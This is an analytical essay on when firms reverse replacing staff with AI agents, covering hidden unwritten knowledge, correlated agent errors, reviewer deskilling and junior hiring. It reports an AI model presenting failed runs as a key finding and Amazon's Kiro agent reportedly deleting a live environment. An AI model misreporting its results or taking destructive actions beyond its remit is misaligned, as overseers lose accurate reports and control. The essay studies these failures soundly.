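Whether a firm reverses a replacement depends on how often the AI system fails, and on whether the firm notices the failures and can afford to return the work to staff. Some features of a job affect only one of these factors, while others make reversal more likely through one and less likely through the other.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, regularly do. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that required judgment. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with too low a limit on how much text they could use, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models. Someone who didn't know how the experiment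 worked could easily have believed it.

The mistakes AI systems make also change as the systems improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger models "fail more quietly", meeting the obvious requirements but missing details that can be found only by combining several sources.

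| Predictor | Effect on failures | Effect on reversal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large share of exceptions | More failures | More likely, but often for the exceptions only | Hong and colleagues' test; Klarna's return to people for complex cases |
| Little written down | More failures | Harder, since new staff also lack the knowledge | Ton and Huckman's shops, where turnover did harm only if managers tolerated deviations; Ford |
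| Long delay before errors show | None directly | Later, or never | Moon and colleagues' devices; Firestone's tires; The Decoder on quiet failures |
| Other teams depend on the work | More failures | Less likely, since other budgets absorb the cost | Jäger and Heining's finding on colleagues in other occupations; the model by Cheng and colleagues |
| Large cut | More, since it reaches harder tasks | Less likely, since rebuilding costs more | Jäger and Heining on rising hiring costs; the railroads; Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' assumption about harder tasks |
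| Former staff available | None | More likely | Commonwealth Bank; Visier's records; the railroads' trouble rehiring |

The evidence for delay and for written procedures is the best in the table because it comes from large sets of records and careful comparisons, but it covers factories and shops where the replacements were people, not AI. The evidence on dependence between teams is thinner, since Jäger and Heining inferred that dependence from wages and Cheng and colleagues from a theoretical model. No study has followed a group of AI substitutions to check which of these features predicted a reversal.

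Large cuts are more likely than small ones to be mistakes, but less likely to be fully undone. A firm that replaces two people normally automates the easiest tasks first, and can rehire two people within weeks if it chose badly. A firm that replaces half its staff has to automate harder tasks too, and would need years to refill the jobs. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the payments firm Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, and its chief executive predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If that cut went too far, Block will probably bring back a few hundred people for particular tasks and adapt to the loss of the others.

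Former staff also become less available with time. In Fofanah's simulation, 94 percent of dismissed workers eventually found work again. That figure can't be applied to real workers, but they surely also find other jobs as time passes. The returning employees in Visier's data had been away for just under six months on average. A firm that discovers a problem after two years will mostly be hiring people who have never worked there.

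### Five kinds of work

Partial reversals are most likely in customer service. A steady share of callers have unusual problems, and callers who get a wrong answer phone again or complain within days, so managers find out quickly. New staff need only weeks of training, which makes the team cheap to rebuild but also makes the work easy to send abroad. Most likely, AI will keep the simple calls and a smaller, cheaper team will take the rest. Some of the harm will persist even so, because callers bear much of it in wasted time.

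Replacement is more likely to last when AI answers employees' questions to human resources. Firms have written rules on leave and benefits, most questions are simple, and employees will report a wrong payslip. IBM's AskHR fits this pattern. A careless response to a rarer case, such as a harassment complaint or a disabled employee's request for changed hours, can lead to an expensive lawsuit, so a sensible firm keeps people to handle these from the start. A few errors will surface very late, such as a wrong answer about a pension that nobody checks until retirement.

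Software maintenance is the hardest of the five to predict. Coding is among the things AI systems do best, and automated tests catch many errors within minutes, so routine fixes will probably stay with AI. Old systems are riskier. A payroll program, for example, may round hours in an odd way because one union's contract requires it, and the only person who knew that may have left. An AI agent that tidies up the code could pass every test and underpay 300 people at the end of the month. Such errors show up quickly on payday, and the firm will urgently want the former maintainer back. It will probably rehire that person as a contractor at a higher rate, much as firms in Whetten and Cameron's chapter hired back people they had paid to retire. This reversal would involve only one or two people and be far more expensive per person than the offshore version.

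A mistaken cut can last longest in quality inspection. If defects appear years after the product leaves the factory, managers will see the saved wages at once but almost none of the failures. By the time warranty claims rise, the inspectors will have found other jobs, and the firm may blame the design or a supplier. The firm is likely to reverse the cut sooner if it learns of missed faults quickly, for instance because a later step on the same line exposes them the same day.

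Compliance staff check that a firm obeys the law on matters such as money laundering, tax and safety. The written rules are thorough, but failures lead to rare, large costs. Suppose an AI agent misses slightly more suspicious transactions than the old team did, which raises the chance of a $20 million fine by five percentage points a year. This adds an average of $1 million a year in fines, but there is a 77 percent chance of no such fine in five years. Most firms in that position would conclude that the replacement worked. Those that are fined may have to rehire even if the reversal rule implies otherwise, because a regulator can demand it. Reversals are therefore a worse guide to how many replacements failed in compliance than in other kinds of work. A firm could learn more by having an outside expert check a random sample of the agent's decisions each quarter.

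These are predictions from older evidence and a simple rule, and only customer service has several known cases to compare them with.

### If AI improves faster than firms can rehire

The main objection is that AI is improving too fast for rehiring to make sense. Recruiting and training a team takes months at best, and new models arrive every few weeks. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in November. By the time a firm has rebuilt its invoice team, the next agent may do the job well.

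The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human judges found that AI agents matched a professional's work on real freelance projects, such as product designs, videos and data analyses. When the test first appeared, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. Fable 5 now does so on 15.8 percent, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Part of the increase comes from better software around the models, but a firm can buy that too. After extended use, Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

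Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost for AI to reach a given test score has dropped about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

However, Kelly Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* a November test in which Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the earlier October round, the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues noted that Epoch would have rejected or returned all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

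The result is less damning than it sounds, partly because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test like this will always consist of tasks that AI still fails. Epoch's tasks are also unusually open-ended, such as planning research or writing short articles, and the October round included only 11 of them. Matching invoices to orders is much closer to the work that AI does well. The test is good evidence that the best models still can't take over a researcher's job, but weak evidence about whether they can take over a clerk's.

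The 13-fold fall in cost also matters less to the reversal rule than one might expect, because it lowers A, while most of the loss in a bad replacement comes from F. Suppose that running the AI system costs $0.1 million of the $0.6 million and the rest pays the people who oversee it. A 13-fold fall cuts that running cost to about $8,000, but a firm whose failures cost $2.5 million would still lose about $1.0 million a year. Roodman and Bye's estimate also rests on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, which they warn are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

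Cheaper AI reduces failures in firms that use a weak model to save money. In the benchmark that The Decoder describes, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for the cheapest model to over $31 for Fable 5. If the price fell 13-fold a year, a $31 task would cost about $2.40 after one year and 18 cents after two. A firm that can't afford the best system for every invoice today could probably afford an equally good one in 2028. There is no comparable remedy for tasks that no model does well.

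Better AI may also make the remaining failures harder to see. If stronger models fail in less noticeable ways, the obvious mistakes that would have prompted a manager to rehire will disappear first. Mollick observes that the gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. Better AI should therefore increase the share of replacements that work, but make firms less likely to notice when a replacement has failed.

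Expecting AI to improve can lead a firm to put off rehiring. By the rule, the firm whose failures cost $2.5 million should rehire. But if its managers expect failures to halve every year, they expect to lose $1.1 million this year, gain $0.15 million next year and gain $0.8 million the year after. The total loss of about $0.2 million is less than the $1.5 million cost of rebuilding, so they wait. If failures don't fall at all, the firm loses $3.3 million over the same three years. If those were the only two possibilities and the firm had to choose now, waiting would have the lower expected cost only if managers were at least 58 percent sure of the halving.

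Counting on a newer model to fix the failures may well be a reasonable bet for work that AI already does nearly right. It is a poor bet where the agent fails because nobody recorded what the clerks knew. A new model won't have that knowledge either, though it may be better at working it out from stock counts and old correspondence.

Managers can also make the same bet every year, because a new model is always about to arrive. Meanwhile, the former staff settle into other jobs and the cost of rebuilding rises. A firm can protect itself by choosing the test in advance. The firm in the example could decide, before it dismisses anyone, to start rehiring if failures still cost more than $1.9 million a year after four quarters, whichever model is due next. To measure the failures, it would also have to pay someone to check a sample of the invoices the agent has approved.

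## How agents fail when unwritten knowledge is gone

When the manufacturer gives its invoices to an AI agent, the agent receives the same half-page procedure the clerks had. The procedure seemed to be enough for the clerks because they did a good deal of work it didn't mention.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that an AI system usually gets only the procedure, while the company also relies on exceptions, judgments and lessons from past mistakes. They draw on older workplace studies, such as Orr's account of copier technicians, who diagnosed faults using stories about cases that the official documents left out.

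Their paper is theoretical, but it gives a plausible reason for the gap. Organizations write down what to do but rarely record when it went wrong. In their example, a rule requires staff to sympathize with an upset customer before discussing a solution, but repeated sympathy only irritates a customer who wants to know the refund amount. If nobody added that case to the rule, an AI system has to guess when the rule stops applying.

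### From half a page to a wrong payment

The clerks handled exceptions, such as the packaging supplier that bills for full pallets. They also turned down requests that appeared valid. For example, the plant manager might approve a $9,000 bill from a repair firm that matches its order. A clerk would hold it because the company stopped using that firm two years ago after a botched job. The ban exists only in an old email and in three people's memories.

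An agent may be better than a clerk at spotting a common fraud, such as a request to pay a supplier through a new bank account, because people have written so much about it. But it can't know about the repair firm unless it happens to find the email. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) makes the same argument about software. Human developers remember earlier design decisions and stop work on a feature that contradicts them, but an agent without that history has no reason to object.

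Clerks also know whom to ask. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) tested whether agents do this by splitting documents among several agents that could message one another. In one task, a lead agent built on OpenAI's Codex had to draft a legal letter about fees without the main contract document, which another agent held. It contacted none of the three agents available to it, drafted the letter from what it had, and planned to flag the missing sources prominently. In the 46 runs where this kind of lead agent sent no messages, it never mentioned the other agents. It did ask another agent for missing files in a different task, so it was able to ask but often didn't consider it.

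Once the clerks are gone, the firm applies the written version to every bill and probably pays sooner. A clerk who left a bill until the end of the thirty-day payment period gave the warehouse time to report a short delivery. If an agent pays on the day the bill arrives and the delivery turns out to be short, the firm has to ask for its money back.

In a field study, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), an agent with access to a team's documents mistook differences between successive versions for contradictions and filled the files with comments about errors that didn't exist. This wasted the team's time, but its members knew how their documents worked, so they could notice and correct the mistake. At the manufacturer, the only visible change is that the warehouse supervisor no longer gets phone calls, and nobody has the knowledge to catch and correct such mistakes.

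Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this masking. Managers see plausible output and conclude that the firm has replaced the ability that used to produce it. Rohde's argument is conceptual as well, but the paper cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked on their own large projects. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI tools' suggestions, and the tools failed to use unwritten knowledge about the projects. Today's tools are far better, but the more lasting lesson is that the people who rejected the bad suggestions were the ones who knew the code.

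### The same mistake 10,000 times

Suppose the manufacturer receives 10,000 invoices a month. If its clerks and the agent both have a 1 percent error rate, it should expect 100 errors a month whichever one processes them. But the agent's errors cluster very differently from the clerks'.

Clerks' slips are mostly independent. If one clerk mistypes an amount on Monday, another is no more likely to do so on Tuesday. The monthly total therefore stays close to its average. If clerks process 10,000 invoices a month and make slips on 1% of them on average, the total will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 months out of 20.

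Copies of an agent share a model and a set of instructions, so they tend to misread a rule in the same way. In the extreme case, every copy reads the rule identically. If the rule applies to all 10,000 invoices and there is a 1 percent chance that the copies misread it, the expected number of errors is 100, but the firm will see either none or 10,000.

Most misreadings would affect only one kind of invoice. The middle row of the table assumes 100 kinds of invoice, 100 invoices of each kind a month, and a 1 percent chance that the agent misreads any given kind.

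| Source of the errors | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Chance of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many clerks making separate slips | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| An agent that may misread each of 100 kinds of invoice | 100 | 37% | 26% |
| An agent that may misread one rule for all invoices | 100 | 99% | 1%, and then all 10,000 |

Bunching matters because large losses can do disproportionate damage. The firm could absorb 100 scattered overpayments, but 10,000 in one month might use up its cash. Shared errors also repeat. The clerks make mistakes on different invoices each month, but if the agent misreads one kind of invoice, it will do so 1,200 times a year until somebody corrects it.

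An error-free first month also doesn't prove that an agent can apply every rule correctly, because the firm may not yet have received the kind of bill that the agent misreads.

Shared errors are easier to repair, though. If the agent misreads one kind of invoice, a random check of 50 bills has about a 40 percent chance of including one. A checker who recognizes the problem can then fix all 100 with one correction, while finding one clerk's typing mistake leaves the other 99 uncorrected. But a checker is unlikely to recognize the problem in the packaging supplier's bills.

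The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the table. Clerks who learned from the same colleague share some mistakes, and copies of an agent sometimes give different answers to the same question. But six clerks, each with their own suppliers and memories, are still much less alike than six copies of one agent.

### Failures at Amazon and Anthropic

Companies rarely publish enough about an agent's failure to show what caused it, though Amazon has given its own account of two disputed outages.

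In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed in one region. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the agent, Amazon's own coding tool Kiro, reportedly decided to "delete and re-create" the environment.

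Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. The employee involved had wider permissions than expected, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true, since an agent can delete a live environment only if someone has given it that access. Missing company knowledge doesn't seem to explain much here, because even an engineer who knew very little about Cost Explorer would be wary of deleting it. Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October, but the reported facts don't show that the cuts played a part.

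Unwritten or outdated knowledge played a part in an incident at Amazon's online shop in March 2026. According to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says this was the only incident that week to involve AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It doesn't say which incident it was.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon had four severe outages in one week, the worst of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Roytburg also cites a Financial Times finding that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but that the line was gone before the meeting the document was written for. AI tools may therefore have contributed to more than one outage.

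The wiki incident follows the same steps as the wrong invoice payment. The written version was wrong, the tool relied on it, and the person who received the advice didn't recognize the mistake. It is less clear whether layoffs contributed. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January, and Rogelberg (2026) mentions the cuts alongside the outages in *‘Proceed with caution’*. But Amazon didn't say in its statement who had maintained the page or whether that person had left. Wikis also go out of date at companies that have never laid anyone off, so the timing is weak evidence.

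Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes a failure whose cause is much better documented. In *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude*, it says that Claude handles 95 percent of its employees' business data questions. Claude relies on "skills", folders of written guidance about which tables to use and what can go wrong with them. Within a month of launch, accuracy on Anthropic's test questions fell from about 95 percent to about 65 percent because the data changed daily and the guidance became outdated.

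This happened without anyone having to leave. The agent still had all its original guidance, but the company had changed since the guidance was written. An analyst who worked with the tables would have heard about many of the changes from colleagues. Anthropic now updates the guidance in the same code change as the data model, so about nine in ten changes to its data models include a guidance update.

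Outdated written knowledge caused two of these three failures, and none of the three shows that staff cuts were to blame. This pattern may partly reflect which failures become public, since overpaid bills are less likely to make the news than an outage at a large online shop.

### Testing agents on facts nobody wrote down

Experiments can separate the effect of missing knowledge from a company's other problems. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 2,500 sales deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, and let agents search its systems.

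The agent was asked two sets of questions. In the first set, the question or a company document stated every rule the agent needed. In the second, the answer depended on a fact that neither stated, and the obvious record pointed to a wrong answer.

One question in the second set was how much service credit, a discount for poor service, the company owed a customer. The contract record showed zero. But on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for each month the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer had done so in four months, so the company owed the maximum of 15 percent. An agent had to find the promise among the calls, recognize that it overrode the contract record, and apply it to the tickets.

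Every model in the table could write and run code to search the records. Each tried the 27 questions with written rules once and the eight with unwritten facts three times.

| Model | Correct with written rules | Correct with unwritten facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 of 27 (93%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 27 (93%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 of 27 (89%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
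| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 27 (81%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |

Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 tied on questions that the written rules covered, but Fable 5.1 answered two and a half times as many of the other questions correctly. A firm that tests agents only on work its procedures cover could easily pick the worse one or conclude that the cheaper one is good enough.

The agents did best when someone had stated the rule aloud. In a version of the test without code, Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all 12 of its attempts at the four questions that depended on a remark in a call. Both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also worked out every time how an old sales report had calculated its totals, though the report didn't explain the method. Firms that keep recorded calls and old reports may therefore give a good agent more information than their written procedures suggest.

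Agents did worst when they had to choose among similar records and only small details showed which one counted. In one question, a customer had received three renewal offers and signed one, and the agents had to work out which. Each offer stated how long its price held, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. On this question and a similar one about two engineering plans, the agents were right once in 72 attempts combined.

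The four strongest agents never declined to answer either of these questions, and they searched less on them than on any of the other six. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a real company, where employees struggle to choose among 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. Tang told VentureBeat that the model is often overconfident and starts its analysis with the first table that seems right. Results improved when the instructions made it spend longer comparing tables before choosing one.

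Ten of the 12 agents got every part of the answer wrong on every attempt at the two hardest questions, although the models came from three different companies. A firm that uses one vendor's agent to check another's might therefore miss errors that both agents make. But Gruenbaum and colleagues didn't record the wrong answers, so the agents may have been wrong in different ways, and comparing their answers would then at least have exposed a disagreement. Copies of one agent also didn't always fail together. GPT-6 Astra was right in one of three attempts at a question about conflicting sales figures.

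The test also used only one invented company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues never measured how people would do on the same questions, so some of the gap could be due to harder questions rather than missing rules. Replacing real staff could go worse than the test, because in the test, evidence for every hidden fact was still somewhere in the company's systems. In a real company, a clerk's phone calls to the warehouse may leave no trace.

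Nobody in the test had left the company, either. *OrgForge* (2026) simulates a firm in which an engineer departs, colleagues take over the open problems, and a replacement arrives 14 days later by default. Testing the same agents before and after such a departure would come closer to measuring what a firm wants to know.

### A memory that doesn't resign

An agent may preserve more knowledge than a team with high turnover, because its stored corrections remain when people leave. If a random 40 percent of a team leaves each year, only 36 percent of the original members remain after two years, and the ambulance data suggest that little of the others' experience still helps the team. An agent that saves every correction would still have all of them after two years.

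In Anthropic's test, Claude answered no more than 21 percent of the company's data questions correctly without written expert guidance, and consistently more than 95 percent with that guidance. This gain is far larger than most improvements in the models themselves would bring in a year.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the guidance somewhat. Anthropic sells the model, wrote the test, and had staff improve the guidance until the agent did well enough on the test questions for their part of the business. Anthropic acknowledges that a high score shows only that there are no obvious gaps. Still, these biases seem unlikely to explain most of a 74-point difference.

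In a smaller example, OpenAI's data agent took more than 22 minutes to answer a question about daily users without saved memory, and 82 seconds with it. This comparison covers a single question and measures speed, not accuracy. Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which the agent couldn't pick out the users in a particular experiment because it lacked the exact label to search for. Saving a correction fixed the problem for as long as the label stays the same.

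Agents also keep better records of their own work than people do. If the manufacturer finds out in March that the packaging supplier has been overbilling, it can list every payment the agent made to that supplier and the documents the agent looked at. Firms can also extract reusable instructions from such logs. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) did this and compared agents with and without the instructions. Without them, agents passed 48.9 percent of the tasks in one benchmark and 26.6 percent in another. Notes that set out a field's concepts and rules gave the clearest gains in the second benchmark, where specialists had designed the tasks.

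However, a log only records what happened while it was running, so it won't include the clerk's call to the warehouse if the clerk left before the agent started.

Keeping the departed clerks' files isn't enough either. Anthropic gave Claude thousands of past queries and reports to search, and checked that it read them before every answer. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, though the files contained the answer to about 80 percent of the questions Claude got wrong. Definitions of business terms that a model wrote from old queries also gave worse results than a smaller set that people had curated. Having people who understood the data decide which source to use for which question did work, but a firm can't ask them to do that after letting them go.

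More guidance doesn't always help. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave an agent expert-written guidance for planning problems that firms solve with mathematics, such as scheduling. The agent's pass rate rose from 17.7 to 21.5 percent on hard tasks, but fell from 62.5 to 59.8 percent on easy ones and from 39.0 to 36.2 percent on medium ones. The guidance covered general methods, not one company's habits, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a clerk's notes. But *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a test on software projects in which guidance helped only a little and sometimes conflicted with how the project worked. OpenAI also found that very detailed instructions often led its agent to take the wrong approach.

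*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) argues that a large firm's agents should share one store of knowledge, because separate instructions for thousands of agents will come to contradict each other. Anthropic does something similar, keeping one official version of its guidance that updates automatically wherever employees use Claude. Corrections and mistakes then both reach every copy at once. Amazon's outdated wiki misled one engineer, but the damage could have been much wider if every agent in the company had acted on the same page without asking anyone. A shared store therefore needs someone responsible for each entry who knows enough to see when it has become wrong.

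Anthropic relies on its employees to correct its agent. It counts how often they reply with phrases such as "that's the wrong table", and another agent searches their messages for corrections and drafts updates to the guidance for a person to approve. Anthropic has no robust way to catch a wrong answer that looks plausible enough that nobody objects. A manufacturer that copied the system and dismissed its clerks would get fewer corrections, and its managers would have trouble telling whether that was because the agent had improved or because the people who used to correct it had left.

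## Whether remaining staff can check the agents and take over

A firm that gives its invoices to an AI agent usually keeps a few people to notice when the agent is wrong and to do the work themselves when it stops. Both jobs need someone who can judge an invoice. People learn to do that by handling invoices, and the agent now handles most of them.

This problem long predates AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants and aircraft, where a machine ran normal operations and a human operator took over when something went wrong. An experienced operator could bring a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner kept overshooting. But physical skills fade without use, so a good operator who had spent months watching a screen might perform like a beginner. Operators also had to take over in unusual conditions, when the job needs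 the most skill.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. A clerk who takes over from a broken agent in late December may remember how to check a bill but not know which suppliers are in dispute that month.

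Watching the agents is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd for a firm to install a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether a result looks acceptable, so this check wouldn't flag the packaging supplier's bills, which look acceptable every month.

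Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on early studies of industrial control, where operators sometimes had only seconds to respond. Some of it applies less to offices, where most invoices can wait a week. Bainbridge advised that a system should shut down if stopping it is easy and cheap, which would be sensible for many agent failures. Checking may be harder in an office, though, because the manufacturer has no instrument that shows a missing pallet the way a plant's instruments show a drop in pressure.

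### Doctors who had worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

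Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the AI system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, six fewer in every 100 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI prompts become less focused without them. They cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected support from AI. Anyone who reviews an agent's finished work is in a similar position.

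However, the clinics also became much busier, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry might miss more, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but patients can differ in other ways.

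The results of the examinations done with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, lower than their unaided rate before it was introduced. Randomized trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight points on average. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work without the AI's prompts, their rate with the prompts should have stayed high. Perhaps the patients or the pace of work had changed, or the doctors also looked less carefully when the AI was on.

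Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study's outcome measure was polyps of at least 5 millimetres, judged by eye, which is less well validated than laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

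| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Later unaided detection |
|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI (39.5 percent), but after adjustment for differences between patients, none of that gain lasted. The data for the experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about five points.

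Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help a firm that needs its staff to take over for a few months, but not people who check an agent while it is running.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at one centre for three years. Their detection rates in examinations without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years anyway. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was largest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right because all 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced.

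These studies suggest that experts who keep doing the work are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill. The doctors did every examination themselves, with or without the AI's marks on the screen. But a clerk whose agent pays most of the bills gets far less practice, so the forgetting studies are probably a better guide to what that clerk will lose.

### Learning with an assistant

Beginners have a different problem, because they may never acquire the skill. In an Anthropic experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this on 52 programmers who regularly used Python. All did two short tasks with Trio, a Python add-on none had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

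The group with the AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they review an agent's work. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked.

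| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
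| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. This suggests people can learn well with an assistant if they use it to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been more curious and would have scored well anyway.

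Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, agrees that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, but makes fair objections to the rest. About half of the assistant's users spent most of their time retyping its code by hand, and excluding them, the group was 25 percent faster. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model. People who work faster also do more tasks, and someone who learns 75 percent as much from each task, roughly the ratio of the two quiz averages, would learn as much overall by doing a third more tasks.

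That argument works only if the extra tasks teach something new, and Goedecke isn't sure it holds. Better models could also widen the gap. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents than from a chat assistant, because they don't have to think about what to ask. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later.

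### Fewer juniors now, fewer reviewers later

Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would lack. Today's reviewers of AI output likewise rely on skills they learned by doing the work themselves. Their successors would normally be starting to learn those skills in their first jobs about now.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. The exposed group is therefore about 19 percent smaller than it would be if it had grown at the same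 rate as the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring and appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on written-down knowledge. These patterns fit the idea that firms are giving AI the work that beginners used to do, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after controlling for education, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

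The Canadian evidence is more mixed. According to Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. A newer Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak market for young workers in general. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed jobs, while rates of losing or leaving a job have stayed about equal. But it also finds that unemployment risk in highly exposed jobs began rising in 2019, too early for generative AI to explain all of the increase.

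French evidence is closer to the American pattern but also uncertain. Insee (2026), the national statistics office, reports that employment has fallen over two years in the sectors most exposed to AI, above all computer programming, and expects this to affect young people entering the job market. Programming's economic output is rising, so weak demand is an unlikely explanation. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that existing studies can't determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because firms' use of it is still modest. It also says that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies that have other causes.

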